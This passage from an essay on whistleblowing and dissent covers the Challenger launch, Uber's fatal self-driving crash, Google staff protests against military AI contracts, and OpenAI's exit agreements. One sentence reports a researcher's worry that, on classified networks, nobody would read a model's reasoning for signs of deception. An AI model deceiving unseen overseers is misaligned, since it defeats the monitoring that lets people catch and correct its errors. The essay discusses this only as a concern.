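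Having specialists in responsible AI can make other employees feel less responsible for it. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) is an interview study of product managers, who decide much of what goes into a product. Some of them, usually at larger companies, had done little about responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it. "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one said. If the specialists can't delay a launch without the product managers, and the product managers assume the specialists have already approved it, the product can be released with a known problem.

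The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports that engineers in technology, finance, chip-making and research could readily name the risks of their systems and the safeguards they wanted. But they lacked the authority to put those safeguards in place, and said that raising concerns hurt them professionally. More training wouldn't fix either problem. The researchers call this situation "ethical awareness without ethical agency" and plan to test it with a larger survey.

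Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two included a controlled experiment. So there is plenty of evidence about what practitioners find difficult, but very little about which changes would lead more of them to raise concerns.

### A poll of 600 engineers

The largest of these surveys to ask about discussing problems is reported in *So Am I Dr. Frankenstein?* by the software engineer Junade Ali (2024). In May 2024, a polling company asked 350 engineers in the United States and 250 in Britain whether their last project had been delivered on time, on budget and to a high standard, and whether they had felt "able to discuss and address problems quickly when they emerged". Projects where the engineer had felt able to do so had an 87% higher success rate. Given Ali's other figures, this works out at about 86% of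 those projects succeeding, compared with 46% of the rest. In the United States, 90% of engineers said they had felt able to discuss and address problems quickly, compared with 79% in Britain.

Using a polling panel helped Ali reach people who wouldn't have volunteered for a survey about ethics. But his single question covered both discussing problems and addressing them, so an engineer who could speak freely but whose managers did nothing would have had no good answer. Respondents also reported both how problems were handled and how the project turned out in hindsight, and someone whose project failed is probably more inclined to remember that nobody listened. Ali was also promoting his own development method, which includes open discussion of problems.

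Ali's definition of success is a more serious problem for anyone interested in safety. If an engineer found a danger and persuaded the company to postpone the release, Ali would have counted the project as a failure because it was late. His result may give managers a reason to welcome bad news about ordinary bugs, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept a halt.

Ali also cites a poll of British software engineers he published in 2023, in which 75% said they had faced retaliation for reporting wrongdoing. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the engineers had reported anything. Those who kept quiet most often gave fear of retaliation from management as the reason.

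### Staff at frontier AI companies

Very few of the people in these studies work at the companies that train the most capable models. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin non-profit that supports insiders at such companies, began an anonymous survey of their staff in 2025. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that 55% of respondents didn't know their company had a whistleblowing policy, although the company said it had one, and that none was confident the government would understand a report or act on it.

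About half also had little confidence that they could judge whether something they saw was a serious risk. Like Ruth, they may take their cue from their colleagues, so a safer channel alone wouldn't help them much.

The percentages are rough. Koch's organisation distributed the survey partly through its own network, which probably reached people who already worried about safety. It also campaigns for companies to publish their reporting policies, and some companies have since changed theirs. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, isn't neutral either. He supports the organisation, and he tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, took his doubts about the safety testing to the board, and says the company removed him from the programme for doing so.

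Better figures are hard to get. When the organisation, now called AIWI, asked AI companies to publish their policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information. AIWI has since started another survey with Coventry University, open to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. To keep out impostors without asking for names, the survey includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer. AIWI plans to publish a report.

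### Doubting that it will help

Fear of punishment and doubt that reporting will achieve anything are separate reasons for staying silent, though they often occur together. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report each in 40–80% of its cases. Everyone in these cases spoke up anyway, so the cases can't show how many others stayed silent because of the same doubts. But they suggest that doubt is common even among people determined enough to become whistleblowers.

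Suppose Ruth would accept a 10% risk of losing her job if a flag were certain to fix the model. If she cares only about the result and thinks the flag has a 5% chance of working, she should accept only a 0.5% risk. A company could therefore make reporting much safer, and she might still not flag the model. Not everyone reasons this way, and some developers have quit simply because they didn't want to take part.

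One developer whom Widder and colleagues interviewed thought that managers might ignore a single ultimatum but would have to respond if a large group of employees threatened to leave. If he is right, each person who joins a refusal makes it more likely to work, and probably safer for the others too. Milgram's experiments couldn't measure the effect on whether a refusal works, because any participant could end the shocks alone. Colleagues may therefore matter more in a company than in his laboratory, at least when an engineer believes the danger is real but stays silent because objecting alone seems useless.

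## Warnings before the Challenger launch and the Uber self-driving crash

In January 1986, a group of engineers jointly objected to launching the space shuttle Challenger because they thought it was unsafe. Their vice-president presented their case to NASA, and a senior NASA official said he would not launch against their advice. Challenger took off the next morning anyway and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

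### The night before the launch

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the evening from participants' testimony. The engineers worked in Utah for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. In each joint of a booster, two rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping. Cold makes rubber stiff, and the engineer Roger Boisjoly compared a cold ring to a brick pushed into a crack where a sponge should go. On the coldest earlier flight, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), soot had got past the main ring. For this launch, Thiokol expected the rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C).

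Bob Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, heard the forecast on the afternoon of 27 January and called the engineers together. He then phoned Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida. McDonald asked for a recommended launch temperature and said that engineers, not programme managers, should make the decision.

At 5:45 p.m. Florida time, Thiokol raised the problem with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Marshall's deputy shuttle manager thought Thiokol was asking for a delay and suggested alerting the head of the shuttle programme. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company was only raising questions, and he didn't report the matter to his superiors.

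A longer teleconference began at 8:45, with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly explained that the rings would move into place more slowly in the cold. Someone asked him to quantify the effect, and he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then recommended against launching if the rings were below 53°F, and Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme, supported him.

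Larry Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, rejected the reasoning. He later testified that he may have said that night that such a rule could delay the launch until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. So Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch by repeating its advice.

Instead, at about 10:30, Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line. The private caucus lasted half an hour. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive there, said they needed to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they felt nobody was listening. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. He then polled Lund, Kilminster and a third vice-president, Calvin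 Wiggins, and all of them agreed to launch. Mason told the Rogers Commission that they "only polled the management people," so none of the about ten engineers in the discussion had a vote.

At about 11, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. In Florida, McDonald kept arguing with the NASA managers in person, and they told him it was not his concern. Kilminster signed the launch approval, so the launch didn't depend on McDonald's signature. According to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed*, Kilminster signed because McDonald refused to, but Mulloy testified that Kilminster always signed these forms.

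Mulloy and Reinartz called the head of the shuttle programme at about 11:30 to discuss the weather where ships would recover the boosters, but they didn't mention the O-rings. The programme head and three other senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

### How silence came to count as agreement

Mason told the commission that he knew his staff well enough to judge what the quieter engineers thought, and he named two he believed supported the launch. When asked whether any engineer had said they had changed their mind, he answered "Not per se, no." Boisjoly recalled no engineer speaking in favour of launching, before or after the caucus. Ebeling agreed with Boisjoly and Thompson but didn't confront the managers that night. According to the Online Ethics Center, he said ten years later that he should have done more.

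In Asch's experiments, one ally was enough to make most people say what they saw. In the Challenger caucus, two respected colleagues objected strongly and the others still said little, perhaps because the engineers had already made their recommendation together and thought their view was clear. The pressure also came from managers and a customer, which makes the caucus more like Milgram's obedience experiments than Asch's.

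NASA's staff could not hear the caucus because every site had muted its line. They learned that Thiokol had changed its advice, but not that two of its seal experts still objected. The commission found that at least some Marshall engineers also had doubts. If Boisjoly had answered Reinartz's question, those engineers would have known they had allies. He testified that he had had his say and respected management's right to decide. By the next morning, Marshall's director had the impression that Thiokol and NASA were unanimous.

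### Having to prove that the launch was dangerous

Lund testified that his company had always had to show NASA that its rockets were ready to fly. But that evening it was trying to prove that they weren't, and he didn't notice the reversal until days later.

The reversal mattered so much because the data were poor. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get measurements of how well cold O-rings spring back, and Mason conceded that the company could not quantify the effect of the cold. Missing data is a reason to wait if engineers have to show that a launch is safe, but it allows the launch to go ahead if they have to show that it is dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, pointed out that anyone who predicted that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five held.

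Ruth would be in Lund's position if her manager asked her to prove that seven bad runs out of 200 will lead to harm. Neither she nor her manager can prove it either way.

A limit agreed in advance would have put the burden of proof back on those who wanted to launch. Mulloy objected to Thiokol's 53°F minimum partly because it was a new rule on the eve of a launch. The launch director testified that if the minimum had been in the launch rules, he would not have launched below it. But a limit's effect depends on the rules for waiving it. In July 1985, after a main O-ring in another joint failed to seal, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and neither the launch director nor the top two levels of shuttle management knew.

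### Overruled engineers, or a risk that had become normal

The commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its advice at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly blamed the private caucus in particular, which he called an unethical forum for the decision.

Mason gave a different account. He said that nobody in the caucus discussed the schedule, that NASA's questioning was no tougher than usual, and that the group reconsidered mainly because McDonald had pointed out that the backup ring was in a good position to seal. Hardy also took this remark as support for the launch, although McDonald opposed it. Mason did accept that his comment about hats could be taken as pressure. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the four executives who overruled the engineers were engineers by training themselves.

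In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined events before that evening and described a *normalisation of deviance*, in which an organisation comes to accept a fault as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. In her account, each flight that returned with damaged rings made the next one look more acceptable, and this could happen without anyone breaking the rules or knowingly risking lives.

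The commission's evidence fits this well. The booster project didn't log O-ring erosion as an anomaly, and reviews in 1985 mentioned it only as another case of a known issue that was not a concern. In the caucus, the managers took comfort from tests in which a ring still sealed with three times the worst damage seen on the cold flight. Feynman asked how a ring that had burned a third of the way to failure could show that worse damage was unlikely. Boisjoly himself had been comfortable flying in warmer weather, even though he knew about the erosion.

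These accounts have different implications for who should have the power to halt a launch. Giving the engineers a vote would have been enough if the managers' decision that night was the whole problem, but the engineers were asking for a warmer day, and would presumably then have launched with the same faulty joint. The commission's account better explains the decision to launch that morning, but Vaughan's better explains why NASA was still using the joint. Her account may also explain why Marshall's director still said, in the *Los Angeles Times*' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*, that he did not think the process was flawed.

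### An email five days before a death

Robbie Miller helped manage the testing of cars on public roads at Uber's self-driving car division. On 13 March 2018 he emailed division head Eric Meyhofer, software vice-president Jon Thomason, and five other executives and lawyers. The Information, which published the email that December, reported that he called the software dangerous. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the technology or the backup driver. He warned that some backup drivers lacked proper training and that some kept their jobs despite repeated mistakes.

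Miller also wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, according to the passages quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported that he proposed putting a second person back in each car. He left Uber the same month he sent the email.

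On the night of 18 March, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and thought an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

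Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber then introduced a tablet that made the notes easier to take, and gave both jobs to the driver. This let the company run more cars with the same staff. According to Fortune (2019), General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, still used two people.

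The change also removed the only colleague who could have seen the operator using a phone. Uber encouraged operators to report each other's infractions, and managers usually checked the video from inside a car only after such a report. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Nobody had reported the operator in the Tempe crash, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed her videos.

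The NTSB traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or manager whose only job was safety. Its list of company values included "do the right thing", according to Fortune. The NTSB's chairman called the crash "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" (Engadget, *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality*, 2019).

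Miller had warned about the poor supervision of operators and the lack of a second person in the car, both of which the NTSB later criticised. Acting on his email might not have saved Herzberg. A second person busy with notes might not have seen her either, and the executives had only from Tuesday to Sunday to respond. But they could have suspended testing within a day, as Uber did the morning after the crash. When testing resumed in December, each car carried two people, and a camera checked whether the driver was watching the road.

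### Being heard without being able to stop anything

Boisjoly and Miller both raised their concerns inside their companies, with people who had the power to act. Boisjoly argued his case at length but was overruled. Miller wrote to seven people in a division that had no safety manager to take charge of his warning. Neither had stop-work authority, although even workers who have it may hesitate to use it.

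NASA could not launch Challenger until several people had approved it, so the engineers had a chance to object, and they could be overruled only after the burden of proof had shifted to them. Uber's cars went out every day unless somebody stopped them, so Miller had the burden of proof from the start. An engineer who objects to a new model's release is in a position more like Boisjoly's, while one who has doubts about agents already at work inside the company is closer to Miller's position and may find it harder to get anyone to make a decision at all.

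*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the study of such disasters to AI. It uses Challenger to argue that people who object need protection, standing and a real ability to affect the decision, as well as permission to dissent. According to the paper, the most important factor is whether the organisation has agreed beforehand that a certain kind of concern will settle the matter, so that nobody has to win the argument again each time.

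Their example comes from the teams that keep large websites running. These teams agree in advance how much a service may fail, and delay new features once it exceeds that limit. Leaders can often override the rule, but the process is deliberately difficult and they have to review what happened afterwards. Ruth's team could similarly agree, before testing, that more than two forbidden uses of a password in 200 runs will postpone the launch. She would then only have to report the number, and her manager would have to justify any exception. Ideally, the manager would justify it to someone outside the team, since Mulloy's waivers show that a limit offers little protection when one manager can quietly set it aside.

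Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the analogy. A website outage soon costs the company money, so the company has its own reasons to keep to the limit. They think that when the harm falls mostly on other people, the commitment has to come from outside the company, for instance from regulation.

### The warnings that nobody investigates

People study these warnings because disasters followed them. Suppose engineers object before 100 launches, managers go ahead with 50 of them, and one ends in an accident. Investigators will find an engineer who was right and managers who didn't listen. They won't look for the 49 engineers whose launches went well, some of whom were mistaken and some right about a risk that didn't materialise that day. Without those cases, nobody can work out how often a warning like Boisjoly's justifies stopping a launch.

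One such warning is on record only because it came on the morning of the accident. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe launch because ice had formed on the launch pad. NASA went ahead. The commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but criticised NASA for again seeming to want proof that the launch was unsafe. It also determined that the ice had played no part in the accident. If the O-rings had held, Rockwell's warning and Boisjoly's would both have looked overcautious, and Vaughan's account suggests that the next objection would have been harder to make.

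Halts that work are also missing from accounts of disasters. At 12:36 p.m. on 27 January, about eight hours before the long teleconference, NASA called off that day's launch because of crosswinds. Nobody knows whether this prevented an accident, and hardly anyone would remember it if the disaster hadn't happened the next day.

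## Google staff against military and surveillance work, 2018 to 2026

Google employees have tried several times to stop the company from selling AI to governments for war or surveillance. In 2018 thousands of them objected to a Pentagon contract, which Google then let lapse. Google signed a much broader Pentagon contract in 2026 despite objections from hundreds of employees.

Most of these employees objected to what a system was for, so fixing it would not have satisfied them. In this they were more like the developer at the payday lender than like Ruth.

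### Project Maven

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, in a programme called Project Maven. An engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, and concern spread, according to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. Many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to choose whom to kill. A letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Maven and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology" then circulated inside the company for weeks. By early April 2018, 3,100 people had signed it, including dozens of senior engineers, Gizmodo reported.

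Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a company meeting, and Google called the work "non-offensive". A spokesman said most of those who signed had done so before the company could explain itself, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. The number of signatures still grew to nearly 4,000, and about a dozen employees resigned in May, according to the Software Ethics Casebook.

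On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. The protest ended Google's part in Maven but did not stop the work already under way, and other companies carried on the programme. A week after Greene's announcement, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Casilli (2018) pointed out in *An open letter to tell Google to commit* that Google would still work with the military in other ways. That October Google dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles.

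That year, a much smaller group of nine engineers in the cloud division declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps a customer's data on computers cut off from other networks. Google needed it to win sensitive military work. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that a senior executive had postponed the feature after hearing their objections.

Giving up Maven also cost Google little money. Greene told staff the contract was worth about $9 million, although internal emails that The Intercept obtained showed that Google's sales staff hoped for as much as $250 million a year.

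### A censored search engine for China

In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google had been secretly building a search engine for China, called Dragonfly, that would block results about subjects such as human rights and protest. Most employees learned about it from the press. About 1,400 signed a letter saying they needed to know what they were building to make ethical choices about it. Google said the work was exploratory and that it was not close to launching anything.

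Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, spent that month raising the matter with his managers. Their answers didn't satisfy him, and he left at the end of August, calling the plan a "forfeiture of our values". In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate hearing that the company had terminated Dragonfly.

*$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) treats Dragonfly's cancellation as a quick success for staff activism. Staff contributed, but members of Congress and human rights groups also attacked the project. According to The Intercept, the decisive opposition came from Google's own privacy team. Dragonfly's developers had been studying searches from a Chinese website without telling the privacy reviewers, who complained when they found out. The developers then lost access to the data. Unlike Poulson, who could only ask questions and leave, the reviewers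 had a recognised role in deciding how Google used such data.

### Timnit Gebru's departure

Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google in 2020 was about the risks of a technology, regardless of who used it. She co-led the company's ethical AI team and had co-written a paper on large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. She and her co-authors warned that such models absorb prejudices from their training text, use a lot of energy and can mislead people with fluent nonsense. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying and criticised the company in an email to an internal group. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says it fired her.

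Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and fell short of the company's standard for publication. Managers can always question the evidence when an employee says a system is risky, but not when an employee simply refuses to work on weapons.

Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter protesting Gebru's departure. Pichai apologised that it had made some staff doubt their place at Google, and the company changed some of its procedures, but it didn't bring her back. In February 2021 it also dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her own email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company. The paper came out in March. Gebru's colleagues could react only after she had gone, when Google would have had to publicly reverse a decision to satisfy them.

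### Dismissals over Nimbus and the end of the weapons pledge

Google had begun to treat activists more harshly by November 2019, when it dismissed four, saying they had broken data security rules. The largest round of dismissals came in April 2024, after employees occupied offices in New York and California to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 people, by the protesters' count. It said all of them had taken part in disruption, while the protesters said some had only been nearby. An occupation is more disruptive than a petition, so the dismissals don't prove that Google would have fired the people who signed the Maven letter.

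The dismissals also drew attention to Nimbus. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, first heard of the contract because of them, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She bought a Palestine hoodie and wore it to the office, but "didn't know what to do" next. Later, a colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons put her in touch with people organising a union, and she stayed another year to help them.

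In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, 5% of its staff, signed a letter against military contracts. They wanted DeepMind to cut off military users and set up a body to keep them from regaining access. Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* quotes one employee as saying they got "no meaningful response". Google said it followed its AI principles and that its Israeli contract wasn't aimed at sensitive or classified military work.

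In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from those principles. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote a post that cited global competition over AI. He has since said that the underlying principle, that benefits must substantially outweigh harms, never changed. But under the old wording, an employee who objected to a contract only had to show that it was for weapons. Now they have to show each time that the benefits don't substantially outweigh the harms, often without knowing what the customer will do.

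### The Pentagon deal of 2026

In January 2026 US federal officers killed at least two people during immigration operations. Google staff had petitioned the company to stop serving the immigration agencies, and Google replied that the agencies were using ordinary cloud services. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote to Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud about it and says he got no reply.

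A larger dispute soon followed when the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months. In March almost 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter against the same two uses, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. A smaller group, including Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. The New York Times reported that the signatures from Google employees made some Pentagon officials more reluctant to rely on Google, because they remembered Maven.

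OpenAI agreed to the Pentagon's terms at the end of February, although it had said it shared Anthropic's limits. Staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

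Google signed the agreement on 27 April, hours after more than 600 employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. More than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice-presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The agreement says the military should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations, and legal experts told Nolan that the limits aren't enforceable. It also requires Google to adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

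Google called the deal an amendment to an existing contract, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). A spokesperson said the company was proud to support national security alongside other leading AI companies. The letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, but a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues hadn't heard of the letter or the deal because Google had never clearly announced the negotiations.

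Turner had expected a petition to fail. He thought Google could do without a hundred ordinary engineers but not without a handful of its stars, so he concentrated on Dean. He gathered about 250 signatures on a private appeal to Dean and drafted 25 pages of contract limits and oversight rules. By Turner's account, senior managers kept telling him that Google wouldn't sign the deal, and the policy staff who were supposed to assess his draft never gave him their conclusion. Dean stayed at Google after the deal, and what he said privately to Pichai has not been disclosed. Turner resigned in June.

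René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, also resigned. In *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), he says he didn't blame his team for staying, because he had a tenured university post and didn't depend on Google's salary. The developers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed made a similar point about who can afford to object.

### Unsafe, or used for the wrong thing

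By 2026 safety and ethical objections had become mixed. The employees who signed the April letter warned that AI systems "do make mistakes" and also wanted to prevent unethical uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026).

Two researchers who resigned in October had different objections. Andreas Kirsch said that current models were "not robust enough" for classified military work and that Google's oversight was inadequate, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori left because she didn't want to help kill people. Better testing and monitoring might have satisfied Kirsch, but a more reliable model could strengthen Liguori's objection. Her concern also differed from that of the more than 1,200 employees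 of several AI companies who had called in July for slower development.

Classified networks make both problems worse. They are cut off from the internet, so Google can't see whether the military keeps to the limits or what errors the model makes. Turner worried that nobody with the right training would be reading the model's reasoning for signs of deception. Ruth might find this sort of danger, but she would have no logs to read after the handover.

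### Have companies learned to resist?

Abdalla argues that staff now succeed less often, partly because companies have adapted by punishing activists and signing contracts they can't cancel under pressure from workers. He searched American newspapers for actions by Google and Microsoft employees up to March 2025 and found 153, reported in 154 relevant articles out of 11,859. They included 33 leaks to the press, 33 petitions and other quiet internal protests, and 25 lawsuits. Only 22 were about war or Palestine, while 43 were about pay, benefits and employment status.

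These figures cover what employees did and why, but not whether it worked, so they can't show that success has become rarer. That claim rests on famous cases such as Maven and Dragonfly, and the evidence that companies adapted comes from press reports. The number of reported actions fell after a peak in the late 2010s. A crackdown could explain this, but as Abdalla says, so could newspapers' choices about what to cover. About 40% of the actions overlapped with those in another database, so newspapers probably miss many actions.

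Abdalla also asked current and recent employees who had taken part in such actions to compare 37 tactics. They thought that resigning in open protest achieved much more than resigning quietly and was only slightly riskier. But only five people completed a full set of comparisons, and activists can be wrong about what works. Abdalla himself wants the movement to develop a more radical wing.

There is better evidence that Google changed its behaviour. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company later closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Israeli officials said in 2021 that the terms of Nimbus prevented the suppliers from cutting off services in response to a boycott. Google also won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and supplied its Gemini models to 3 million Pentagon personnel, according to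 The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

It is harder to show that these changes caused the defeat in 2026, because Google might have signed even with open mailing lists. By then, technology companies had laid off many employees, Google's rivals had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the government had punished the one company that refused.

### What gave staff leverage

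The number of signatures is a poor guide to whether a protest succeeded. The shares below are rough and use the headcount at the time of Alphabet, Google's parent company, except for the 2024 letter, which uses DeepMind's.

| Protest | Signatures | Share of staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | nearly 4,000 | 5% | Google didn't renew the contract |
| Dragonfly, 2018 | 1,400 | under 2% | Google ended the project |
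| Gebru's departure, 2020 | nearly 2,700 | 2% | Google changed procedures but didn't bring her back |
| DeepMind letter, 2024 | 200 | 5% | No change |
| Classified Pentagon work, 2026 | about 1,000 | 0.5% | Google had already signed the deal |

The 2024 letter had the support of as large a share of DeepMind's staff as the Maven letter had of Google's, but it achieved nothing. Dragonfly ended after a smaller share of staff had protested. Staff who did not protest may not all have opposed the work. In a 2020 survey, Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page found that most American AI professionals felt positive or neutral about working with the Pentagon.

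Scarce skills seem to have mattered more, at least when people could withhold them from a particular task. The nine engineers who refused to build the air gap delayed a feature Google needed. In 2026 the Pentagon was buying access to the same general model Google sells to everyone else, so engineers had much less military work to refuse. An engineer who did not want to contribute to military use had to stop working on Gemini altogether.

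Press attention worked best when Google could easily meet the demand. In October Liguori told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. British colleagues found the same clause in their own contracts and complained on an internal messaging platform. Within two weeks Google had said it wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left and had removed the lifelong ban from new contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. It did not change the wording of existing contracts. Kirsch says that he had raised the clause through a formal disclosure in September and that nothing changed.

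Google could have afforded to lose the contract it signed in April, so the price explains less than it seems to. Reuters put such deals at up to $200 million each, far more than Maven's $9 million but only about 0.05% of Alphabet's annual revenue. Refusing had probably become riskier, because Anthropic's treatment suggested that the government might retaliate against the rest of Google's business. In February Google had quietly withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, giving a lack of resources as the official reason. So the company could still turn down military work when it could do so without openly defying the Pentagon.

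Liguori now thinks that petitions were not enough and that staff should have gone on strike. Her former colleagues in London are trying to form a union. After talks with Google failed, two unions asked a British government body on 12 November to order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has listened to both supporters and opponents of the union and acted in good faith.

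Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the organisers want employees to have a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. That would make it safer for an engineer to say no, but it would not be stop-work authority, because Google could still give the project to someone else, including staff in California whom the union wouldn't represent.

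## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The developers Widder and colleagues interviewed worried about losing their next job, but OpenAI's staff could also lose pay for years they had already worked.

### Shares that staff own but can't sell

AI start-ups pay their staff partly in equity, a stake in the company. The equity *vests*, or becomes the employee's own, in stages. If Ruth joined with $2 million in shares vesting evenly over four years and left after three, she would keep $1.5 million and lose the rest. Employees generally regard vested shares as money already earned, like last month's salary.

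OpenAI was a private company, so its staff couldn't sell vested shares on the stock market the way Google's staff can. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which a company lets employees sell their shares to investors. OpenAI decided when to hold one and who could take part.

OpenAI used this control in two ways when employees left. Departing employees had 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity, according to documents obtained by the news site Vox, and in some cases OpenAI gave them only seven days. When one person refused and consulted a lawyer, the company changed its threat and said he could keep his shares but not sell them in future tender offers.

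The promise lasted for life. Futurism, quoting Vox, reported that signatories could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post, reproduces a clause that made anyone who broke the agreement liable for all damages OpenAI might suffer. It estimates that more than 500 people may have signed.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. The following year he urged its chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety". He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. In April 2024 he resigned, telling his team he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and refused to sign the exit papers. He valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*, while TIME put it at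 about $2 million.

A LessWrong user, simeon_c, proposed that AI safety funders repay Kokotajlo for some of the equity he had given up, to encourage others to refuse. Kokotajlo replied that the equity had probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. At his own valuation, losing it would have left the family with about $300,000. He added that they were doing fine, and that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. He had no particular accusation ready and wanted to be able to criticise the company later.

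After refusing to sign the exit papers, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. But the exit papers barred anyone who signed from mentioning them, so someone who hadn't signed could much more freely tell colleagues what OpenAI was asking people to sign.

### Six days in May

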